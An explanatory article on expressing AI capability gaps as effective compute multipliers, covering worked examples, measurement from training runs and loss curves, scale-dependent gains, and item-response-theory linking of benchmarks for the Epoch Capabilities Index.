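# Expressing capability differences between AI models as effective compute multipliers

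## What it means to say a model is worth ten times the compute

A compute multiplier expresses the capability gap between two AI models as a ratio of training compute. It is the compute a fixed training method would need to match the stronger model, divided by the compute the same method would need to match the weaker one. If model B is "worth ten times the compute" of model A, a developer using that method would need ten times as much compute to match B as to match A. Forecasters use these multipliers to describe the pace of AI progress, and AI companies have used them to decide when a new model needs another round of safety tests. The multipliers also come up in the debate over export controls on chips.

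The models are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it works through a body of data. The policy paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations the computer performs in that process. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, also written 6e24.

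Two developers who use the same amount of training compute can end up with very different models because their training recipes differ. A recipe includes the architecture of the network, the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and many smaller choices. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also includes how compute is divided between a larger network and more data, since a poor division wastes compute.

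Researchers measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and usually report the percentage it gets right. If the recipe stays the same, performance improves regularly with training compute, and the curves fitted to this pattern are called scaling laws. The best-known ones describe a model's error in predicting the next token of text. Benchmark scores are less regular, but over a middle range they tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of points. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a made-up example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60% (Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). The curve flattens as a benchmark becomes too easy, because scores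 can't exceed 100%.

### Why compute makes a useful unit

The same gain in benchmark points can represent very different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The first gain cuts errors by a factor of about 500, while the second cuts them by less than half. Gains on different benchmarks are even harder to compare. For example, it isn't obvious whether ten more points on a mathematics test are a bigger advance than ten more on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

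Combining many benchmarks into one score broadens coverage but doesn't supply a meaningful unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a single capability number to each of 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and its GPT-5 scores 2.65. The gap of 1.05 means little on its own because the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, both set by reference to one benchmark that the researchers picked as an anchor. One remedy they suggest is to measure in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", which puts OpenAI's o1-mini about half a jump above GPT-4. This helps only readers who have used both models, and only to the extent that they remember how the two compared.

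Compute has a true zero, so ratios of it make sense, and it also matters outside the test. A company can count it, price it and buy more. A government can restrict the chips that supply it, and *Training Compute Thresholds* describes how regulators increasingly use training compute to identify models of potential concern. If a gap in performance is worth a factor of ten in compute, one can at least ask how much ten times the compute would cost and how soon somebody could afford it.

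### Three quantities that are easy to mix up

Suppose a laboratory trains three models with the same recipe and changes only the scale. They use 1e24, 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP and score 40%, 50% and 60% on a benchmark. These models are the reference family, and the line through their scores is the reference curve. Two other developers then release models, each trained with its developer's own recipe. Model A used 2e24 FLOP and scores 50%. Model B used 1e25 FLOP and scores 60%.

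A model's effective compute is the training compute the reference family would need to match its performance. Model A matches the family's middle member, so its effective compute is 1e25 FLOP. Model B matches the largest, so its effective compute is 1e26 FLOP. A model's physical compute is the amount its developer actually used to train it, which was 2e24 FLOP for Model A and 1e25 FLOP for Model B.

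The compute multiplier between the two models is the ratio of their effective compute: 1e26 divided by 1e25, or 10.

The compute-equivalent gain of a training recipe is how many times as much compute a reference recipe would need to get the same result. Model A's developer used 2e24 FLOP to get a result that would take the reference recipe 1e25 FLOP, so its recipe has a gain of 5. Model B's developer used 1e25 FLOP to get a result that would take the reference recipe 1e26 FLOP, so its recipe has a gain of 10.

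| | Physical compute (FLOP) | Score | Effective compute (FLOP) | Gain over the reference recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2e24 | 50% | 1e25 | 5 |
| Model B | 1e25 | 60% | 1e26 | 10 |
| B divided by A | 5 | – | 10 | 2 |

The bottom row contains the identity on which everything else rests:

compute multiplier = ratio of physical compute × ratio of efficiency

Here that is 10 = 5 × 2. B's developer spent five times as much compute as A's and got twice as much out of each unit. It would be wrong to say that B used ten times the compute of A, and equally wrong to say that B's recipe is ten times as good as A's. (It is ten times as good as the reference recipe, at that scale.)

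The identity always holds because effective compute is physical compute times the gain, but its factors can mislead. The factor of 2 compares A's gain at 2e24 FLOP with B's at 1e25. Some recipes' advantage over their rivals grows with the budget, which is called scale dependence. If A's recipe is one of these, A's developer might have reached a gain of 8 or 10 with B's budget, and the apparent difference in method would shrink or vanish.

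The reference curve also gives values between its three points. In this example the score is 40 + 10 × log₁₀(C / 1e24), where C is compute in FLOP, so a model that scores 55% has an effective compute of about 3.2e25 FLOP. A three-point difference in score corresponds to a factor of two in effective compute, so small errors in a score become large errors in the multiplier.

Usage varies. Amodei uses "2x 'compute multiplier'" to mean an innovation that gets the same 40% on the coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. This is a compute-equivalent gain as described above, except that he measures it in dollars, so it also includes gains from better hardware. He says Anthropic and its competitors constantly find small multipliers of about 1.2x and occasionally find one of about 10x.

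*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the phrase in another sense. Jaffe and Sherburn had AI models and human experts direct machine-learning experiments, and compared how many hours of chip time each needed to reach a given result. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert attempts. This ratio counts the compute used by the experiments, not the compute used to train Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the number depends on the tasks, the budget and the baseline, which is true of every multiplier of this general kind.

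### Where the idea came from

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure progress in methods separately from growth in spending. They calculated how much compute later image classifiers needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. In a part of the paper they labelled speculative, they combined efficiency gains with the growth of the largest training runs to estimate the growth in effective compute. They defined this term by imagining researchers who scale up the models of 2012 to the abilities of 2018 with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Between 2012 and 2018, the physical compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million.

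Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model of many published results instead of direct measurements. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image classification halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This wide interval indicates that efficiency is much less certain than spending.

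Research on agents that learn video games by trial and error produced a version of effective compute under another name. Game scores don't rise smoothly with training. In the shooting game StarPilot, for example, an agent needs real skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) therefore measures performance in compute instead of score. It defines an agent's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute that would train a model of any size in a given family to the same score. Because the comparison is with the most efficient member of the family, nobody can inflate the result by choosing a badly proportioned reference model.

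The term compute-equivalent gain dates from the end of that year. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, were comparing techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Each technique had its own favourite benchmark, and they wanted a "common currency". Their procedure has four steps:

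1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues point out that the gain depends on the model family, because the relationship between compute and capability does too. They also note that a technique with a gain of 5 on one benchmark isn't necessarily as useful overall as five times the training compute. Extra training tends to improve performance on every task, while learning to use a calculator mainly helps with arithmetic.

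The largest published figures come from language models. In a 2024 study, Ho and colleagues extrapolated from their estimated halving times that improvements in training methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. They caution that their data include no direct comparison showing a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, and that some of the innovations behind the figure may do little for small models.

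AI companies adopted the unit while it was still being developed. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes OpenAI's 2023 promise to evaluate its most advanced models at every twofold increase in effective compute during training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. One way a model could qualify was through a fourfold increase in effective compute on risk-relevant tests. In a footnote, Anthropic calls the concept "fairly new" and reserves the right to replace it. The July edition of the following year, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still uses the arithmetic. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. A year at double the rate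 of progress would bring an 81-fold scaleup, because two ninefold steps multiply.

Forecasters also convert in the other direction, from effective compute to ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* starts from a guess that better software would increase effective compute a million-fold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. The rest of the essay is about what that increase would mean in ability, because the unit makes gaps easy to add up and compare but doesn't by itself show what a model can do.

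### From the example to real models

Models A and B were easy to compare because they were scored on the same test as the reference family, their scores fell on that family's curve, and their training compute was known. With real models, a researcher has to establish each of these conditions.

The first step is to get a reference curve, most cleanly by training a series of models with a single recipe, which is expensive at the scales that matter. Next, models tested on different benchmarks need a common scale. Researchers build one with item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. Converting a gap in capability points on that scale into compute requires a slope. In the invented example the slope is ten points for each tenfold increase in compute, but on a real capability scale it has to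 be estimated. Finally, dividing the multiplier into more compute and better methods requires knowing how much physical compute went into each model, which companies are often reluctant to disclose. Amodei, for example, would say only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train.

Each of these steps involves a choice, so a compute multiplier may mostly reflect the chosen tests and reference family rather than the two models. In the example, suppose a second reference family also scores 50% at 1e25 FLOP but needs only 4e25 to reach 60%. Models A and B haven't changed, but B's effective compute drops to 4e25 and the multiplier falls from 10 to 4. B's developer still used five times as much compute as A's, so the efficiency ratio falls from 2 to 0.8, and A now appears to have the better recipe instead of B.

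The efficiency gains measured for real training recipes can also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from training experiments on older and newer architectures that the same series of models can show exponential progress in efficiency against one baseline algorithm and none against another.

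## Measuring a multiplier with controlled training runs

The cleanest way to measure how much compute a better recipe saves is to train models with both the old recipe and the new one, at several scales and on the same data. A researcher then plots each model's performance against its training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the two recipes' curves.

These experiments usually measure performance by loss instead of benchmark scores. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured on text it hasn't trained on. Loss is expressed in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2.3 nats means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about one in ten. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows,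 so a few training runs can establish the curve of loss against compute.

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If A is the old recipe and A′ is the new one, a model trained with A′ using compute C/f(C) performs as well as a model trained with A using compute C. For example, if A needs 1e20 FLOP to reach a loss of 3 nats and A′ needs 2e19, then f(1e20) = 5. A published "gain of 5" is the value of f at one point, and it holds at other compute levels only if f is constant. f is undefined where one recipe stops improving before it reaches the other's loss, because no amount of compute would close the gap.

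### Reading one curve at the other's loss

The measurement follows the procedure in Davidson et al. (2023), with loss as the measure of performance. The key step is to find the compute at which A's curve reaches the loss that A′ achieved. A's curve consists of only a few trained models, and this loss nearly always falls between two of them or beyond the last, so the researcher has to interpolate or extrapolate.

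One option is to join neighbouring points with straight lines. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) does this to test a small change to position encoding, the part of a model that carries information about token order. The standard method, RoPE, rotates pairs of numbers inside the model at fixed speeds, so the angle between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. LeRoPE lets training adjust the speeds, which adds 32 parameters. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with each method. They call the result a "compute multiplier". Because the two models in each pair used the same physical compute, the multiplier and the compute-equivalent gain are equal.

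For example, their models with 217 million parameters each took about 3.9e18 FLOP to train. The RoPE model reached a loss of 2.9035 and the LeRoPE model 2.8978, which is 0.0057 lower. The next larger RoPE model took about 9.5 times as much compute and reached 2.6304, which is 0.2731 lower than the smaller RoPE model. The reduction in loss from using LeRoPE is therefore 2.1% of the reduction from moving to the larger RoPE model.

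The compute multiplier calculated from these three losses depends on how loss is assumed to fall between the measured points. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, the multiplier is 9.5 to the power 0.021, or about 1.05, and if it falls linearly with compute itself, the multiplier is 1 + 0.021 × 8.5, or about 1.18.

The lower figure is much more accurate. A real loss curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a straight line between two measured points, plotted against raw compute, lies above the curve and overstates the compute that RoPE would need. Karypis and colleagues interpolate against the logarithm of compute for this reason. Training models at more sizes also reduces the error because it narrows the gaps between measured points.

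Chance also matters when the gain is this small. Karypis and colleagues repeated the runs at two sizes with three random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. At 217 million parameters, the same calculation on each seed gives gains of roughly 1.04, 1.05 and 1.07. At 2.5 billion parameters, they report from a single seed that RoPE needs 3.4% more compute to match LeRoPE. LeRoPE's loss at this size is lower than every RoPE model's, so they had to extend RoPE's last line segment past the data. The true curve flattens, so the extension is too steep and 3.4% is probably an underestimate.

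*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to test ADANA, an optimizer that gives weight to a longer history of past steps as training goes on. It compared ADANA with AdamW, a standard optimizer, on models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. AdamW needed up to 40% more compute to reach the same loss, which gives ADANA a compute multiplier of up to 1.4. A developer who switched to ADANA would therefore save up to 29% of their compute (1 − 1/1.4), although the paper also describes the gain as a 40% saving.

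A controlled comparison is fair only if the researchers tune both sides equally well, so ADANA's 40% advantage depends on which version of AdamW it is compared against. Ferbach and colleagues found that a better schedule for weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, improves AdamW by about 10% on its own. Against this stronger AdamW, ADANA's advantage is a little over 30%. They also report that studies disagree about Muon, another optimizer. Two benchmark studies found that it gains a little over 10% on AdamW at scale, while another, which adjusted weight decay to the width of the model, found 30% to 40%.

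### Fitting a formula, and trouble near the floor

Another option is to fit a formula to the old recipe's results and invert that. The usual one is

L = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is compute, and a, b and E are constants estimated from the data. E is the floor, or irreducible loss. Text is never fully predictable, so some loss would remain even with unlimited compute. Solving for compute gives

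C = (a / (L − E))^(1/b)

If the old recipe reaches loss L and the new one reaches L′ with the same compute, the gain is ((L − E) / (L′ − E))^(1/b), where E is the loss floor. The exponent b is small, often around 0.05 to 0.15, so the formula raises the ratio to a high power. Small errors in the losses or in E have little effect on the result while both losses are far above the floor, but near it the denominator becomes tiny and the same errors change the result greatly.

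In the invented example below, b is 0.1 and the new recipe's final loss is always 0.02 nats lower than the old one's. The last two columns show the gain under two assumed floors that are only 0.02 nats apart.

| Old recipe's loss | New recipe's loss | Gain if E = 1.70 | Gain if E = 1.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | 2.68 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.75 | 1.73 | 165 | 29 |

The assumed loss floor hardly affects the multiplier in the top row. In the bottom row, the same improvement in loss corresponds to a compute multiplier of 165 or 29, depending on the floor, which nobody can observe directly. If the new model's loss fell below the assumed floor, the formula would not give a multiplier.

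When the gain is small, uncertainty about the floor can distort the estimated gain even if the losses are far above the floor. Karypis and colleagues fitted the formula to their five RoPE models, whose losses were all above 2.3 nats. The best fit had a floor of 0.64, but every floor from 0.3 to 1.0 fitted the five points with a typical error below 0.006 nats. The differences between methods that they wanted to measure were similarly small, at 0.003 to 0.010 nats. At the largest size, a floor of 0.3 gives LeRoPE a gain of 0.982, while a floor of 1.0 gives 1.118. A gain below 1 is impossible here because LeRoPE had a lower loss than RoPE at every size.

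Straight-line interpolation avoids this problem because its curve passes exactly through each trained model. With the best-fitting floor, interpolation and the formula agree to within 0.009. Karypis and colleagues use interpolation for their main result and the formula as a check. But interpolation can't go far beyond the largest trained model, so estimating the gain at a hundred or a thousand times the tested compute means trusting a formula, including its exponent. In Ferbach and colleagues' data, the fitted exponent for AdamW ranges from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on how high they allow the floor to be.

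### Gains that change with scale

Suppose two recipes approach the same loss floor, the old one with exponent b and the new one with exponent b′. Setting their losses equal gives f(C) proportional to C^(1 − b/b′). If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how different innovations in language models behave, mainly by comparing two architectures, the LSTM and the Transformer. An LSTM, the leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The researchers trained both on the same web text, with models of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately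 for each architecture. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs.

After subtracting a floor of 1.9 nats, they found an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. These values make f(C) grow as C^0.28, so the Transformer's gain nearly doubles for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 nats and 29 at 4.4 nats. The fitted curves give a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as the 2023 level, the curves imply a gain of 352 even for an early Transformer that divides its compute poorly between parameters and data.

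The compute multiplier of Transformers over LSTMs depends on the loss or compute budget used for the comparison. The figures of 7.9, 29, 77 and 352 all describe the same change of architecture, and each is incomplete without its loss or compute budget.

Most of the other innovations they tested had small gains that barely changed with scale. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and measured the compute it needed to reach 5.3 nats:

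| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent as the optimizer | 1.67 |
| Normalizing signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains from separate components overstates their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reverting four components to older versions. The product of the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would do worse there than in its own car, so the swap exaggerates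 how much the newer engine contributed. The 1.33 comes from fitted curves. When they used individual training runs instead, the gain over the Retro Transformer was 2.7.

The exponent was 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as independent of scale, which is reasonable within their experiments. But if the difference in exponents is real, the gain would grow by a factor of about 1.6 between 1e17 and 1e22 FLOP.

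The gain from dividing compute better between parameters and data also depends on scale, although the exponent doesn't change. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase parameters and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. The gain is a factor of about 18 at 1e24 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3e22, but almost exactly 1 at 1e19, so an experiment at that smallest scale would have found no advantage.

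The estimated total gain over LSTMs at the 2023 level is 3,360, including a literature estimate for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The new architecture and the better division of compute account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate from published results was 22,000, about 6.5 times as high.

The experiments give good evidence that the gain rises with compute, but the figure of 3,360 is much less secure than those of 7.9 and 29. It comes from extending the curves to tens of thousands of times more compute than the largest experiment used. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the curve in place at 1e16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that little research exists on how to scale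 LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

The optimizer and position-encoding experiments show how hard it is to predict whether a gain will grow or shrink with scale. LeRoPE's gain fell from about 1.07 at the smallest size to 1.03 at the largest. ADANA's grew over the sizes that Ferbach and colleagues tested, while the gains of Muon and another rival, AdEMAMix, shrank. ADANA's advantage rises with scale when one of its constants is set to 0.85, but declines when that constant is 0.75. A rise within the tested range also may not continue beyond it. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve with two exponents, the exponent that governs large scales was nearly identical for every optimizer, at 0.029 to 0.030, which suggests that ADANA's advantage would level off.

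### One pair of recipes, several correct answers

A developer that improves its recipe usually increases its compute at the same time, so there is more than one way to calculate the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through two of them with invented numbers. In his example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 1e25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3e25 FLOP and a better recipe.

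The company can compare at full size by using the 2025 recipe's curve to find how much compute that recipe would need to match the 2026 model. The 2025 recipe would need 1e26 FLOP, and the 2026 model used 3e25, so the gain is 1e26 / 3e25, or about 3.3.

A lab can also measure the multiplier by training a model with the 2026 recipe on only the 2025 budget of 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 recipe would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the multiplier is 2.5.

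Both calculations are correct. In the notation of Gundlach and colleagues, they are two values of one function, f(1e26) = 3.3 and f(2.5e25) = 2.5. The company could also keep the 2025 model as its target and measure how little compute the 2026 recipe needs to match it. Davidson doesn't include this case, but if the multiplier follows a power law in compute through his two points, it would be about 2.1 here.

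| What the company holds fixed | New recipe's compute | Old recipe's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model | 3e25 | 1e26 | 3.3 |
| The 2025 budget | 1e25 | 2.5e25 | 2.5 |
| The 2025 model | 4.8e24 | 1e25 | 2.1 |

The right figure depends on the question. The full-size comparison is the natural choice for explaining why the 2026 model is better than the 2025 one, because it describes the models the company trained. To estimate what the new recipe would have achieved without extra compute, the company should use it to train a smaller model. Davidson cares about that case because it bears on whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. He guesses that the large efficiency gains people attribute to AI companies come from full-size comparisons, which would make those estimates too high for his purpose.

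The scale also matters when combining gains from successive years. Suppose a 2027 recipe needs half as much compute as the 2026 recipe to match the 3e25 FLOP model. It then needs 1.5e25 FLOP, while the 2025 recipe needs 1e26, so the combined gain is about 6.7 (3.3 × 2). Multiplying 2.5 by 2 gives 5, which is wrong because the 2.5 gain is for a smaller model.

Changing the reference recipe can affect the multiplier even more than changing the scale. Gundlach and colleagues examined a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The gain grows exponentially, by about 63% a year, when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. All the models in the series use the same recipe, so the growth comes entirely from LSTMs becoming less efficient relative to Transformers as compute budgets rise.

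### Why outsiders can rarely do this

All of these calculations require the loss curve of at least one recipe, at or near the scale of interest. Producing one takes a lot of compute. Ferbach and colleagues used the equivalent of about 22 years on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and their largest models each took around 7e20 FLOP. The 2025 model in Davidson's example would take more than 10,000 times as much.

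AI companies can afford to produce such curves for their own recipes but rarely publish them. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research organisation where Davidson works, says the companies hold the data needed to settle these questions. Davidson urges them to release it, and GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* says better data on the efficiency of leading models is essential.

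Even a company with a complete curve for its own recipe would struggle to place a competitor's model on it, because loss depends on the test text and on how the model's tokenizer splits that text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their models with one tokenizer and one dataset. Rival companies choose their own tokenizers and data, and a model that predicts longer tokens can have a higher loss per token without being any worse at predicting the text. Comparisons between companies therefore usually have to start from something outsiders can observe for both models, such as their answers to the same benchmark questions.

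## Placing models tested on different benchmarks on one scale

Schools have long had to compare students who took different exams. Suppose one class averages 70% on exam A and another averages 60% on exam B. The first class may be stronger, or exam B may be harder, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

The examiners can find out by linking the forms. They can print the same ten questions on both. If both classes average 65% on those ten, the classes are about equally able and form B is harder. The examiners can also have some students take both forms and see how much lower those students score on form B.

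Comparisons of AI models rely mostly on shared test-takers. Two benchmarks seldom have questions in common, but an evaluator can run the same model on both, and it won't get tired or remember the first test. (Equating, the strictest kind of linking, makes scores on two tests interchangeable and requires more than a few shared test-takers.)

### Ability, difficulty and slope

Researchers do this linking with item response theory (IRT). In its simplest version, each question, or "item", has one parameter:

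p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

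Under this formula, the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one test-taker's odds by another's on the same question cancels the difficulty δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The formula therefore assumes that the stronger test-taker's odds are higher by the same factor on every question.

A second version adds a slope:

score = σ(α(C − D))

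C is capability, D is difficulty and α controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Some researchers apply this formula to whole benchmarks, where the score is the percentage of questions a model gets right. The slope, α, then reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off in writing a 1,000-question benchmark. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark can detect small differences between models, but only over a narrow range of capability. If their difficulty varies widely, it covers a wider range, but its measurements are noisier.

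The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a capability score published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale but have different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
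| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A score near either end of a benchmark's range provides little information about a model's capability. The expected score rises by about α × p × (1 − p) per ECI point, where p is the current score. On ARC-AGI, that is about five percentage points when a model scores 50%, but about one when it scores 95%. An error of three percentage points in the measured score therefore shifts the implied capability by about 0.6 ECI points at 50% and about 3 at 95%.

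### Solving for everything at once

The data are a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and many empty cells. If the researcher already knew each benchmark's difficulty and slope, every score could be turned directly into a capability:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

where s is the score and ln(s / (1 − s)) is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log odds. If the researcher already knew the capabilities, the scores would reveal the difficulties and slopes. In practice all three are unknown, so a computer estimates them together. It starts from rough guesses, predicts a score for every filled cell, and adjusts the numbers until the predictions are as close to the real scores as it can get them. Empty cells have no effect on the fit.

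An invented example with four models and two benchmarks is small enough to solve by hand.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | – |
| Model Q | 73% | 12% |
| Model R | 88% | 50% |
| Model S | – | 88% |

P and S have no benchmark in common, but Q and R took both.

1. Set the scale by giving X a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's capability is then its log odds on X, which are 0 for P, about 1 for Q and about 2 for R.
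2. Use Q and R to work out Y. R scores 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty equals R's capability, 2. From Q to R, capability rises by 1 and the log odds on Y rise by 2 (from −2 to 0), so Y's slope is 2.
3. Place S. Its 88% on Y corresponds to log odds of 2. Dividing by the slope puts S one unit above Y's difficulty, at 3.

S is therefore three units above P. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for S on X and about 2% for P on Y.

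The scale chosen in step 1 was arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. We can therefore say that the gap from P to S is three times the gap from P to Q, but not that S is three times as capable as Q.

Linking the benchmarks requires enough models tested on both. If R had not been tested on Y, Q's 12% would still constrain Y's difficulty and slope, but many combinations of the two would fit it perfectly. If Y's slope were 1, its difficulty would be 3 and S would have a capability of 5. If the slope were 4, the difficulty would be 1.5 and S would have a capability of 2. If Q's score on Y were missing too, S could have any capability.

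A formula without slopes needs only one shared model, because it assumes that both benchmarks separate models equally well. That assumption fails in the full table, where Q and R are one unit apart on X and two units apart on Y, so without slopes no single pair of abilities can reproduce both gaps.

An error in one model's score also affects the estimates for models linked to it. If R had scored 90% on X instead of 88%, the same calculation would raise S from 3 to about 3.4, even though S's own result hasn't changed. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's ECI can shift slightly for this reason when Epoch adds results for other models. With dozens of shared models, individual errors partly cancel.

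According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI uses Epoch's method but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the internal scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab advises analysts to consider why data are missing when they choose a method. In AI evaluation, the gaps are far from random, because evaluators rarely run new models on old, easy tests and developers may publish only their best results. Epoch tries to offset selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

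Sparse data caused problems when the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab rebuilt the index with extra benchmarks and human test-takers. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that only 6% of the lab's table of scores was filled, with an average of about six scores per test-taker. When the researchers tried to estimate four separate skills for each test-taker, repeated runs produced different answers. The runs gave consistent answers only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family usually improves on the last. Eight of the older question-answering benchmarks had no results from models released after mid-2024, so estimates of newer models' question-answering skill came mostly from the assumptions.

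### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues fitted the formula with a slope to whole-benchmark scores. Their table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks had scores in 1,324 of its 6,802 cells, or about 19%. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to link the benchmarks to one another.

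The fit has 255 unknowns, made up of one capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues fixed two of them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. There are about five scores for each remaining unknown. The fit minimises the squared errors, with a mild penalty on large parameter values, and usually finishes within seconds.

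Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent set-up. Others came from outside sources, where the prompts and the software around the model can vary. If a model had several results on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest.

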